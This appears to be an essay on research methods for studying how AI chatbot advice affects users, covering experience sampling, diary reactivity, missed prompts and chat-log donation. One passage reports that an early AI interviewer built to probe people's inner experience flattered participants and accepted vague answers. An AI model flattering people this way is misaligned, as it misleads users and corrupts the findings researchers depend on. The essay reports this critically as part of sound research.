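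*y*ᵢₜ = *b*₀ + *b*₁(*x*ᵢₜ − *x̄*ᵢ) + *b*₂*x̄*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢₜ

Suppose the researchers want to know whether consulting an AI advisor in the past hour predicts a person's mood, rated from 0 to 100.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *i*, *t* | The person and the prompt |
| *y*ᵢₜ | Person *i*'s mood at prompt *t* |
| *x*ᵢₜ | 1 if person *i* consulted AI in the hour before prompt *t*, otherwise 0 |
| *x̄*ᵢ | Person *i*'s average of *x*, which is the share of her prompts that follow a consultation |
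| *b*₀ | The predicted mood of someone who never consults AI |
| *b*₁ | The within-person difference: how much higher or lower a person's mood is after a consultation than at her other prompts |
| *b*₂ | The between-person difference: how much average mood differs between people whose shares differ by 1, that is, between never and always |
| *u*ᵢ | How far person *i*'s average mood lies above or below what the model predicts for someone with her share |
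| *e*ᵢₜ | Whatever else affected her mood at that prompt |

Subtracting *x̄*ᵢ from *x*ᵢₜ separates the two comparisons. The first bracket then shows only whether this prompt was unusual for this person, not whether she is a heavy or a light user.

Suppose two people each answer 50 prompts, with *b*₀ = 75, *b*₁ = 10, *b*₂ = −50, and *u* and *e* both zero. The light user consulted AI before 5 of her prompts, so her share is 0.1 and her average mood is 75 − 50 × 0.1 = 70. The heavy user consulted AI before 25 of his, so his share is 0.5 and his average mood is 75 − 50 × 0.5 = 50.

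| | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts after a consultation | 5 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Mood at those prompts | 79 | 55 |
| Mood at the other prompts | 69 | 45 |
| Average mood | 70 | 50 |

Each of them feels 10 points better after a consultation, but the heavy user feels 20 points worse on average. If a researcher pooled all 100 ratings, ignoring who gave them, mood would average 59 after consultations and about 60 at other times, and consulting AI would seem to make people slightly unhappier. This happens because the heavy user supplies most of the ratings after consultations, and his ratings are low throughout.

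*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a two-wave survey of chatbot users, reported a difference of this kind between people. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This could be true even if every user felt better after each chat. It could also be partly because unhappy people turn to chatbots for company. A negative *b*₂ is consistent with both possibilities.

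### Why feeling better afterwards is not the benefit

Because *b*₁ compares each person with herself, it removes every stable difference between people, such as age, temperament or a chronic illness. But it can't be treated as the effect of the advice, because people ask for advice when something is wrong, and the comparison doesn't remove the reason a person consulted the chatbot at four o'clock on Tuesday and not on Wednesday.

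Suppose a man's mood is normally 60. An argument with his manager brings it down to 40, and he asks a chatbot how to deal with her. An hour later he is at 50. Without the conversation he would have recovered to 45, so the chatbot has raised his mood by 5 points. If all his consultations are like this, the model's estimate of *b*₁ is −10, the difference between 50 and his usual 60, which makes the advice look harmful. A researcher who instead compares his ratings just before and after the conversation gets +10, twice the true effect.

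Adding his previous rating to the model helps only if he answered a prompt between the argument and the chat. When prompts come about three hours apart, he often won't have. The researcher needs to know how he recovers from similar arguments without the chatbot, so some trials randomise whether a person uses it on each occasion.

### Adding a record from the phone

Studies of smartphone use show how to establish at least the order of events. Elmer, Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional associations between smartphone usage and momentary well-being in young adults*, combined prompts with the phone's log of which apps people had open. One sample of 225 people in Spain and two of 17 and 13 in the Netherlands completed almost 12,000 questionnaires. For each questionnaire, the researchers looked at phone use in the hour before and the hour after.

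People felt worse and lonelier than usual when they had used their phones more than usual in the preceding hour, especially for social media. They also used their phones more in the hour after they reported feeling lonely. A single survey question about phones and loneliness would have mixed these two patterns.

The associations were weak, with standardised coefficients between 0 and 0.08. If a person's mood has a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale, a coefficient of 0.08 means that an hour with one standard deviation more phone use goes with a mood difference of a little over one point, which no user would notice. Momentary effects of AI advice may be larger, because people ask about things that are bothering them, but researchers who expect large effects will probably recruit too few people.

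The same design would suit studies of chatbots. The log would show when the app was open, so participants wouldn't have to remember, and the questionnaire could be shorter. But the log wouldn't show whether someone had asked for a soup recipe or about leaving a husband, so the prompt would still need to ask whether the person had sought advice and what about. Similarly, the app in the loneliness study recorded calls, text messages and time spent in social apps, but people still had to report how lonely they felt.

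### Missed prompts

People don't answer every prompt. In their meta-analysis, *Ecological momentary assessment*, Wrzus and Neubauer (2022) pooled the results of a sample of 477 articles from psychology and related fields and found that participants answered 79% of prompts on average. Other reviews found similar rates. *Understanding health behaviours in context* found 81% for studies of habits such as exercise, drinking and smoking, and Peeters and colleagues found a median of 77%.

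Response rates vary a lot around these averages. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* gives a pooled rate of 79%, but its prediction interval runs from 49% to 93%, so a new study of such patients could plausibly find a rate anywhere in that range. The European adults with activity trackers answered 63% of prompts.

People don't miss prompts at random. If they did, a response rate of 79% would do little harm. The odds that one of those Europeans answered were 23% lower at weekends than on weekdays, and they were also lower in the afternoon and evening than in the morning. In other studies, according to m-Path's *Predictors of response compliance in ESM / EMA research*, people are more likely to miss the first prompts of the day. The pattern depends on who the participants are and how they live, and a researcher can't assume it is harmless.

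Missed prompts can make advice look better than it was. Suppose that 20 of a woman's prompts come after she has consulted a chatbot. Ten times the conversation has calmed her and her mood is 70, and the other ten times it hasn't and her mood is 40, so her true average is 55. If she answers nine of the ten prompts when she is calm but only five when she is still upset, the researcher sees an average of about 59. Nothing in the data looks odd, because a response rate of 70% is ordinary.

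Researchers can make this worse by excluding participants who answered too few prompts, typically fewer than a third, as they did in 46% of the studies that Peeters and colleagues reviewed. Some of those people were probably just bored, but others may have been the participants having the worst fortnight. A phone log offers a partial check. If someone answers most prompts but stops responding after long late-night conversations with a chatbot, the researcher knows which hours are missing, though not how she felt in them.

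### What studies involving AI have done

Few researchers have applied experience sampling to AI, and their methods vary widely. Diefenbach, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable AI*, had 32 students in a research seminar spend ten days documenting their encounters with AI and what they gained and lost from them. The researchers describe this as a type of experience sampling, but it is closer to a diary study because the students wrote when they chose, without prompts, and handed in a summary at the end.

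The researchers extracted 720 statements from these accounts: 315 on encounters, 173 on gains and 232 on losses. The most common gain was saving time (22% of gains), and the most common loss was losing skills (23% of losses). The larger number of losses doesn't mean that AI did these students more harm than good, because students who made more statements count for more, and the losses include job cuts and monopolies, which no student experienced during the day. Even one student's statement that "you become lazy" is a theory about the long run. With random prompts, the researchers would have asked students what they were doing at that moment and whether they had first tried to do it themselves. The 315 encounters come to about one per student per day, far too few for a complete count when encounters include anything from ChatGPT to Netflix recommendations.

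A study of role-play companions, chatbots that keep up a fictional character, came closer to experience sampling. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a platform with characters modelled on popular ones from the site Character.ai and recruited 102 adults in Australia who had used such companions before. For seven days, participants chatted for about ten minutes a day and chose an emoji for their mood at login, after five minutes and after ten. They then stayed off the platform for a week. They filled in the PHQ-8, a standard eight-question depression scale, at the start, after the week of chatting and after the week off.

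The researchers divided participants into four groups by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Mood tended to rise during the sessions, and the rise was statistically significant in three of the groups. Depression scores fell over the first week in the two groups that started with the most depression, but in one of these, the Mild Distress Group, they rose again in the week without chats. Deng and colleagues conclude that companions can give short-term relief while masking longer-term deterioration.

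The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. The group whose scores rebounded had only ten members. The test statistic reported for the rebound (Z = 1.05) gives a p-value of about 0.29, which is far from significant, but the p-value printed beside it is 0.040. The error is probably in the p-value rather than the Z, because the rebound is less than half as steep as the same group's earlier fall, which had a Z of 2.66. Regression to the mean predicts that fall, since these people were grouped by their high scores on the first day. If the rebound is real, it might mean that the chats had been helping and that people missed them. The data can't settle this because every group had chats during the first week.

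The study collected all 2,142 mood reports from 102 people, who each reported three times a day for seven days. No reports were missing because the questionnaire popped up inside the chat, but this also meant that the researchers never asked about mood at any other time. They found that people felt better after ten minutes with a character than when they logged in, but could not tell whether ten minutes with a friend or a magazine would have improved their mood as much.

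In a third project, Carmon, Bersch and colleagues built an AI interviewer for descriptive experience sampling (*Capturing Inner Experience At Scale*, 2026). The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed this method, in which a beeper goes off at random and an interviewer later helps the participant describe exactly what was in her mind at that instant. Because the method requires trained interviewers and many hours, studies rarely have more than ten participants.

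Such interviews are useful because fixed scales can suggest answers to people. The question "How reassured do you feel?" implies that chatbots reassure people, much as the daily question about emotions did in the diary study by Cao and colleagues. The AI interviewer instead asks what, if anything, the person was experiencing at the beep. It scores each description on 11 qualities, such as whether the person has kept to that moment and whether she has separated what she experienced from what she inferred. It treats new details as uncertain until the conversation has established them.

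Carmon and colleagues first instructed a language model to imitate Hurlburt's transcripts. It strayed from the moment of the beep, accepted vague answers and said things to please the participant. The current version has explicit rules against praising participants or confirming their interpretations, but the researchers have not yet formally compared its interviews with those of human experts. The tool could one day help researchers find out what goes through people's minds when they read a chatbot's advice. The comparison matters more for this use than for others, because an interviewer prone to flattery would be poorly suited to the subject.

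### A second prompt for the same advice

Even if participants answer every prompt, one sent an hour after a consultation mostly measures relief. If a chatbot tells someone that a mole is harmless, they will feel better within the hour, whether or not the chatbot was right. Someone told to see a doctor may feel worse but end up much better off. Asking more often won't solve this, because the outcome of the advice hasn't happened yet.

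One remedy is to add a measure taken less often. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a four-week study of chatbots for stress, 60 adults at a university discussed a recent source of stress with a chatbot every two days and rated their mood before and after. After every fourth session, or about every eight days, they also completed a ten-question scale of perceived stress. The researchers could check whether people who felt better after each chat also became less stressed over the month. The study compared two chatbots, one with a memory of data from a wearable device, but didn't assign people to them at random. A general stress score also can't show which of a dozen conversations helped, or whether anyone acted on the chatbot's suggestions.

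A scheduled second prompt about one piece of advice can do more. In some experience-sampling studies, an event already triggers a period of extra questionnaires, and Peeters and colleagues count these among the designs that adapt to what participants report. For advice, the event would be the consultation. The user would record the problem, the advice in a sentence, how bad things are now and when she expects to know whether the advice has worked. An hour later, she would get a prompt on her phone to report how she feels. On the date she chose, she would get another that shows the sentence she wrote.

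In the first prompt, researchers might ask the woman with bad sleep how worried she is about the coming night. In the second, two weeks later, they would quote the plan and ask what time she got up that morning, whether she had coffee the previous afternoon and how long she slept. These questions measure separately whether she followed the advice and how she slept, and they cover only the past day, so she doesn't have to summarize two weeks from memory. Sending the second prompt on three consecutive days would be better than sending it once, since any single night can be unusual.

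The right delay before a follow-up question depends on the advice. A day is enough for a frozen phone and two weeks may be enough for sleep, but a job application could take three months, and no feasible delay is long enough for a pension. For the mole, the useful question after a few weeks is whether a doctor has looked at it and what the doctor said.

Fixing the date in advance is important because if the woman can report whenever she has something to say, she will tend to report when the plan has worked, as she did with her friends. A scheduled prompt also reaches her when the plan has failed or she has forgotten the advice. Those results are worth having because Capel and colleagues found that people often try a suggestion briefly and drop it. If she doesn't answer, the researcher at least knows which result is missing.

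The second prompt may remind her to do what the chatbot recommended, which is a form of reactivity. Her sleep could also improve on its own within two weeks, so a good answer on day 14 doesn't prove that the advice helped. Researchers can improve the comparison by having people record each problem before they decide whether to consult AI, and by sending the same delayed questions about every problem. They could then compare the spells of bad sleep she took to a chatbot with those she took to her sister or left alone. She would still choose which spells to take to the chatbot, perhaps the worst ones, but the researchers would have her rating of how bad each one was at the start.

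## Experiments on how keeping a record changes behaviour

If a follow-up prompt reminds the woman with bad sleep to get up on time, she will sleep better during the study than she would have with the advice alone, and the researchers may attribute the difference to the chatbot. Psychologists measure this reactivity by randomly assigning who keeps a record, or how often, and comparing the groups. Their experiments suggest that recording pain hardly changes it, but recording something a person is already trying to change can have a sizeable effect.

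They usually express the effect as a standardised difference, *d*, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Keeping a record can also change people's answers without changing their behaviour. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, describe a study of 706 adults whose time per questionnaire fell by 32% over a week, and another in which the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts. In a study of AI advice, participants might learn that reporting a consultation brings up five more questions, and start saying they hadn't had one. Reported consultations would then fall while real ones stayed the same, and researchers would need a second source, such as the chat history, to detect the difference.

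### Pain and mood

Stone, Broderick and colleagues (2003, *Pain*) randomly assigned 91 chronic pain patients to four levels of momentary monitoring with an electronic diary. Over two weeks, they found little sign that monitoring changed the patients' pain or their later recall of it. Patients who were prompted more often answered no less reliably. But each group had only about 23 people, so a comparison of two groups would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out small effects.

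Patients often believe that keeping a diary affects them. In *Electronic diary assessment of pain-related variables* (2005), 71 people with chronic jaw pain made entries three times a day for about two weeks, and 73% said afterwards that the assessment had affected them. *Asking Too Much?*, a trial in which young people with arthritis switched between reporting schedules in random order, found no statistical effect of the schedule on how much pain interfered with their lives. Some of them still felt that frequent reporting had changed their emotions or fatigue. One parent thought it had made a child's pain worse, but the child hadn't noticed any change. These are beliefs about causes, and people can be mistaken about a diary's effects on them for the same reasons they can be mistaken about a chatbot's.

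Results for mood are less consistent. In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* (2024), participants became clearer about their feelings as the study went on, regardless of how often they were prompted. Eisele, Vachon and colleagues (2023) also found changes in mood and emotional awareness in *A mixed-method investigation into measurement reactivity to the experience sampling method*, but the students in their two-week study became less aware of their emotions. The number of prompts had no consistent effect in that study either. In *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life*, a week of reporting only positive or only negative emotions produced no detectable change in mood or depressive symptoms.

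A meta-analysis, *Ecological momentary assessment of mind-wandering*, found that people reported less mind-wandering in studies that prompted them more often, perhaps because the prompts made them notice their wandering thoughts and return to what they were doing. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, since studies with many prompts probably also differ in other ways from studies with few.

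### High scores on the first day

People tend to report more anxiety and symptoms the first time a researcher asks. For decades researchers saw scores fall after the first interview and couldn't tell whether the first answers were too high or the later ones too low. In *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018) investigated this by randomising the day people started.

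Their first experiment followed law graduates preparing for the bar exam, along with their partners. Most couples kept diaries for 44 days, beginning five weeks before the exam, and the others gave their first report on a later day. Two weeks before the exam, first-time reporters scored 0.82 standard deviations higher on morning anxiety than graduates who had already kept a diary for three weeks, and 0.80 higher on physical symptoms. A week after the exam, when many graduates were on holiday, first-time reporters still scored 0.84 higher on anxiety. This comparison included only 23 couples reporting for the first time, but the difference is hard to explain unless first answers are too high.

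Reports of hours spent studying were not elevated in this experiment, but they were in the second, with premedical students (*d* = 0.43), so factual questions can also be affected. In the third, which surveyed students every two months, the effects on students' reports about themselves were only 0.15 to 0.29. Their first ratings of a roommate's distress were also slightly higher, which suggests that the elevation comes from how people answer rather than what they feel.

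Cerino, Schneider and colleagues (2022) dispute how general this effect is. They analysed seven experience-sampling studies in *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect*. Shrout's participants were all students, recent graduates or their partners, and the effect may be smaller in other groups.

When the first score in a diary is too high, the error adds to regression to the mean. In the earlier calculation, someone who sought advice at a distress score of 70 could expect to score 62 next time without any help. If she also starts a diary that day and her first score is half a standard deviation too high, she will write down 75. She will then seem to have improved by 13 points instead of 8, even if the advice had no effect.

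### Asking what people intend to do

Asking people whether they intend to do something can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which students who answered questions about their intention to exercise reported 12% more exercise two months later. The question may bring the behaviour to mind, or make people notice how little of it they do.

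Reviewers disagree about how much asking people to state their intentions or predict their own behaviour changes what they do. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) combined 116 tests and found an average *d* of 0.24. The effect was larger among students and for behaviour that was easy or socially desirable. In a commentary on that review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) concluded that the case for using such questions to improve public health was so far limited.

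*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) covered only randomised trials and health-related behaviour, but also counted questions about past behaviour. Across 43 studies with more than 104,000 people, the average effect was 0.06. It was −0.02 in the six studies with plans registered in advance and 0.09 in the other 37. Miles and colleagues also found signs that studies with no effect had gone unpublished. In one of the largest registered trials, almost 40,000 people were sent a letter about bowel cancer screening. About half were also sent a questionnaire, which didn't raise attendance.

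The smaller estimate is more credible, but it is an average over very different behaviours. The effect was 0.50 for flossing (from only two small studies), 0.21 for physical activity and 0.03 for drinking. Asking people about their intentions after a chatbot conversation, as researchers did in a British trial of AI advice, will therefore probably make little difference to their behaviour on average. It could matter more when the advice is easy to follow, such as leaving a phone outside the bedroom.

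### Keeping track of a goal

Recording progress has a larger effect than answering a questionnaire once. In *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016) combined 138 trials with almost 20,000 participants, who had goals such as losing weight or controlling their blood pressure. Prompting people to monitor their progress improved their results by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. Correcting for apparently missing studies reduced this to 0.19, although Harkin and colleagues argue that the correction goes too far when results vary as much as these do. Many of the trials also gave participants goals, plans or feedback, so even the corrected figure doesn't isolate the effect of record-keeping.

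What people monitored made a large difference:

| What people monitored | Effect on behaviour | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as snacks eaten | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Outcome, such as weight | 0.17 | 0.62 |

By this pattern, if the sleeper keeps a diary of her coffee and getting-up times, it should mostly change her habits, while recording how long she slept could lead her to try many things, including some the chatbot never mentioned.

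Effects were also larger when participants wrote their progress down (0.43, against 0.29 when they didn't), and when they reported it to someone (0.47, against 0.19 when they kept it private). The trials being compared differed in other ways too, but a research diary is both written down and reported, so it is probably one of the kinds of monitoring that change behaviour more. Monitoring can also make behaviour worse. In one study that Harkin and colleagues mention, people who monitored their sun exposure with a meter spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn.

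Keeping a food diary can change some eating habits and not others. In *The observer in the Pocket* (Allmeta, 2026), 82 people recorded what they ate for eight days. Recording affected how much fruit and vegetables they ate, but not their snacking. In a separate part of the project with 1,072 people, participants considered it easier to add healthy food than to give up unhealthy food. The dissertation's review of studies that measured health behaviour digitally and in the moment found mostly small effects (*d* of about 0.3 or below). Most of that evidence concerns physical activity.

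### How a diary could change the use of AI advice

No experiment seems to have measured how keeping a record changes the way people use AI advice. The experiments on health and mood suggest four ways it might, though these are inferences rather than findings.

Keeping a diary may lead people to consult the AI more often. Asking a chatbot is easy, the diary reminds them of it, and they may feel that an empty form lets the researchers down. This could happen even without the payment per consultation that Cao and colleagues offered. People who already worry about relying on AI too much might instead ask less often when they see how many entries they have made.

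People who keep a record may also ask better questions. If a participant who sleeps badly has to describe her problem in a sentence on a form and say how long it has lasted, she has most of a good prompt before she opens the chatbot. She may then get better advice than if she had just typed "can't sleep", in which case the study will overestimate the quality of the advice that ordinary users receive.

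Asking users to rate accuracy, as Capel and colleagues' form did, could make them more critical. They might check a dose or ask for a source because they know they will have to judge the answer. They might then give lower ratings than other people but have better outcomes, because they would discard some of the bad advice.

The fourth route, following the advice more often, has the best support from other fields. A sleeper who records in a diary every evening whether she kept to the plan is monitoring a goal and reporting the result to someone else. She may therefore keep following advice, good or bad, that she would otherwise have dropped after two days. As a result, a diary can exaggerate both the benefit and the harm of an AI advisor.

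### Measuring reactivity and reducing it

The simplest test is to randomise how often people record. Researchers could assign participants to one, three or six prompts a day and count their consultations in the chat logs. If people with six prompts consult the chatbot more than the others, the prompts are probably responsible. The test could miss reactivity that does not depend on frequency. If one prompt a day is enough to make people think about their use of AI, for example, all three groups will change equally.

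Researchers can estimate how much keeping a diary changes use by adding a group that shares its logs but keeps no diary. If diarists average 14 consultations in two weeks and the log-only group averages 10, then, chance aside, keeping the diary has raised use by 40%. People who share their logs still know that someone will read them, and some users resolve to change their habits after seeing their own. Researchers should therefore collect the logs at the end and not show them to participants during the study. Chat histories also include use from before people joined. A sudden rise on the day of enrolment, in either group, would suggest that taking part had changed their behaviour.

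Neither test shows whether keeping a diary changes how much the advice helps. Researchers can test this with the Solomon four-group design, which the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949. They randomise separately who keeps a diary and who gets the advice, then measure the outcome in the same way for everyone at the end.

Suppose the chatbot's plan adds 30 minutes of sleep a night for people who follow it. Without a diary 40% follow it, and with a diary 60% do. Keeping a diary also adds 10 minutes by itself, perhaps because people go to bed earlier when they have to write down the time. If people with neither sleep for 360 minutes, the four groups will average:

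| Minutes of sleep a night | No advice | Chatbot's advice | Benefit of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diary | 360 | 372 | 12 |
| Diary | 370 | 388 | 18 |

The advice adds 12 minutes of sleep for people who use a chatbot in the ordinary way. A trial in which everyone kept a diary would estimate the gain at 18 minutes. A study with no comparison group, in which people slept for 360 minutes beforehand and then received both the diary and the advice, would attribute a gain of 28 minutes to the chatbot.

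The design needs many participants. If sleep varies between people with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, about 500 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the average benefit of 15 minutes at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the six-minute gap between 18 and 12 would take about 12,500 people, because the gap is small and both benefits are uncertain estimates. A researcher who only wants to know the benefit in ordinary use would do better to run just the two groups without a diary, which takes about 800 people. Some researchers save effort by using three groups, as in one trial of feedback on students' drinking that Miles and colleagues list, but without the fourth group they can't calculate how much the diary changes the benefit.

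Most diary studies will never be that large, but even a small one can discard its first week. Allmeta notes that reactivity typically fades after the first day or two and recommends such a "burn-in" period, and Shrout and colleagues suggest dropping the first observations or letting people practise with the questions. A full week allows some margin and includes each day of the week once. The discarded week should come before the advice, so that the sleeper's inflated first scores don't become the baseline for judging the plan. Discarding it won't remove lasting effects, such as a habit of checking the chatbot's claims that she may pick up from keeping the diary.

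The last remedy is to ask questions only after the outcome is known. A question can't change what someone has already done, so researchers could let the sleeper consult the chatbot, wait two weeks and only then ask whether she followed the plan. The chat history preserves the advice, and a sleep tracker could record her sleep. But she would have to remember how closely she followed the plan, and knowing how well she slept might bias her answer.

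A study can test whether its early questions are worth the reactivity they cause. In the two-prompt scheme from the previous section, the app could show the first form, where users write down the advice, after a random half of consultations and send the later questions after all of them. If people follow the advice in 60% of the cases with the form and 40% of those without it, and there are enough cases to rule out chance, the researchers will know that writing the advice down makes people more likely to follow it.

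## Self-reports compared with chat logs

Chat logs can show whether keeping a diary has increased someone's chatbot use and whether the person describes that use accurately. Researchers who have compared self-reports with logs find that people are often wrong about how much they use AI, what kind of help they ask for and why they want it. But most of these comparisons test people's memory of past months or years rather than what they record on the day.

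### How much people use AI

Researchers studying phones and social media encountered mismatches between self-reports and logs before those studying chatbots did. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (2021), Douglas Parry, Brittany Davidson and colleagues pooled 106 comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.38 between reported and recorded use, so recorded use accounts for only about 14% of the variation in people's reports (0.38²).

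Errors this large can hide real effects. Suppose the true correlation between using an AI advisor and feeling lonely is 0.30. If people's errors are unrelated to loneliness, the correlation in a survey will be about 0.38 × 0.30 = 0.11. If lonely people tend to overestimate their use, a survey might show a correlation even when there is none.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied workers on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants for online studies. They surveyed 2,500 workers and asked 504 of them directly whether they had used AI to help complete a study, and 11% said yes. In the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers, 68% had used it on a study at least once. Embarrassment probably explains little of this gap. The rest of the surveyed workers saw lists of statements and reported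 only how many were true, so no one had to reveal their own AI use. Some lists included the statement about AI and some didn't, and the difference in average counts gave an estimate of 14%, not significantly higher than 11%.

The gap is smaller than it looks. Those 408 people all used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the people surveyed. If the other 37% had never used AI on a study, the true figure for those surveyed would still be about 43%. But the 408 had also submitted more than 1,700 studies each on average, and a single use years ago, or a single error by the program that classified the chats, was enough to count someone as having used AI on a study. Only 13.5% of them had used ChatGPT on at least 2% of their submissions, which is close to what the survey found. People may have answered the survey as if it asked whether they regularly use AI on studies. People can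 also misjudge how often they use AI on simple tasks, as Yu, Cheng and colleagues found in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026).

### How people donate their chats

Researchers outside the AI companies can't see anyone's chats, so they ask people to donate them. ChatGPT lets users export their whole history, and European data protection law gives people a right to the data a company holds about them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, used this right to collect the histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries, paying each person $5.

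Some researchers never see the text of the chats. In *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of the environmental impact of chatbots, participants ran a script on their own exported data and reported only the number of queries. That number doesn't show how many queries asked for advice. AI companies can study chat logs without asking users to donate them. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI linked users' answers to a pop-up survey with automatic labels for their conversations.

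Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, built a data donation website that labels chats without giving the researchers the text. A participant uploads her chat history, which her browser unpacks. The site sends the messages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for labelling and shows her charts of the results. She then downloads a file of labels, dates and totals, which she can inspect before deciding whether to share it. The researchers never store her conversations, but Google's system receives them, and the site tells her this before she uploads anything.

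### What people ask for

Cheng and colleagues wanted to know how often people ask AI to settle a personal question for them, which they call using it as an oracle. They paired four such requests with four that leave the conclusion to the user.

| Task | Oracle request | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Does this text mean she is upset? | What are some ways to read this text? |
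| Judging conduct | Was my manager unfair? | What would make the criticism fair or unfair? |
| Choosing what to do | Plan my evening | What could I do this evening? |
| Writing to someone | Write her a message saying I can't come | Make my draft warmer |

The 52 participants donated 140,834 messages, about 22% of which were personal requests of these eight kinds. Before seeing any results, they reported which kinds they had made in the past six months and ranked them by frequency.

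When a kind of oracle request was among a person's three most frequent kinds in the logs, she left it out of her own ranking or put it in the bottom three 49% of the time, compared with 19% for alternatives. Ranking all eight kinds at random would put any one of them in the bottom three 38% of the time, so participants did better than guessing on the alternatives but not on oracle requests. They also claimed alternatives they seldom used. When someone ranked an alternative in her top three, it was in the bottom three of her logs 40% of the time, compared with 12% for oracle requests. Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent kind, about twice as many as guessing would produce.

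The figures were still 49% and 19% when the researchers counted only the last six months of messages, so these errors aren't due to the survey asking about a shorter period than the logs covered.

Some of the mismatch probably comes from the wording. Participants ranked getting more information to make a judgment second, but the matching category came second to last in the logs. That category covered only requests about the considerations on each side of a moral question. Someone who looked up mortgage rates before deciding whether to buy a flat could truthfully say that she had used AI for information, but the program would classify her request as factual and exclude it. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) has a similar problem. Students reported whether they had used AI as an assistant, a peer or an expert, but two students might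 have given different answers only because they understood the labels differently.

### How often the program was wrong

To test the labels, two people independently classified 219 messages, chosen so that rare kinds of request were well represented. The program agreed with one of them on 72% of the messages and with the other on 74%. After adjusting for chance, agreement was 0.67 and 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two people agreed with each other no better (0.67), so there is no clearly correct label for many of these messages.

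The program's mistakes somewhat favoured the study's conclusion. It labelled 120 of the messages as oracle requests, while the two people labelled 108 and 106. It did worst on requests to interpret a person or situation, where one person agreed with only 9 of its 30 labels and the other with 14. Many of the rest were really requests for a judgment. Those are also oracle requests, so these mistakes don't change the total, but they do change the ranking of the eight kinds, on which the 49% depends. An excess of about 12% in oracle requests seems too small to explain the whole difference between 49% and 19%. I trust the direction of the result more than the exact percentages.

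Almost all participants (92%) agreed that the report on their chats was accurate. This is weaker support than it seems, because the study had just shown that the same people didn't know their own habits well. But the charts came with examples from their own messages, so participants could check the labels against those.

### Who donates, and what donors resolve

To qualify for the survey, people had to have had more than 50 conversations with AI and regularly use ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Of the 932 people who began it, 139 qualified and 52 finished. People may have been more likely to drop out if their chats were embarrassing and more likely to stay if they were already curious about their habits.

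Donors can differ from other users in ways that matter for research on advice. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, asked Character.AI users for their chats, and those who agreed were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more to them and reported lower well-being. The researchers adjusted their results with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate, but this relies on assumptions about why people donate that are hard to test. When Sehgal and colleagues asked earlier donors for a second set of records, the 55% who agreed used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't. This is more reassuring, but everyone in that comparison had already donated once, which only 767 of 2,884 eligible people had done.

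The charts surprised many of Cheng and colleagues' participants. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" When asked how their use compared with their ideal, 23 said they used AI too much, 25 about the right amount and 4 too little. When asked to name a change they would make, 19 said they would rely on AI less for judgments and decisions, 7 wanted to use AI more, 6 wanted to share less personal information and 6 had no plans to change.

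The researchers had avoided mentioning possible harms, but the charts called the two styles "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". The first label is unflattering, which may have produced some of the regret. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone kept a resolution. A second donation three months later could show whether they did. Preferably, it would include a comparison group of donors who had seen no charts, since people might change their habits anyway.

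### Why people want help

When Cheng and colleagues asked participants why they take personal questions to AI, 81% said it is available when they need it and 58% said it feels less judgmental than a person. Researchers can partly test such reasons with chat logs. If people use AI because it is available, they should ask more often at two in the morning than when their friends are awake. But an experiment about writing provides better evidence on stated reasons.

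In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Lai, Buçinca and colleagues invented 16 work emails that varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work each saw 15 pairs and chose which email in each pair they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. They gave a reason for each choice and ranked the four features by importance at the end.

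Participants ranked urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06, but it had no correlation with their choices across the 16 emails. Effort, which they ranked almost as high (2.18), had a correlation of 0.60. They were roughly right about effort and wrong about urgency, so Lai and colleagues go too far in calling this a complete inversion of people's preferences. The zero correlation for urgency is also an average across emails. Participants wanted help with urgent routine emails more than with urgent unusual ones, so urgency may have mattered in some cases and not in others.

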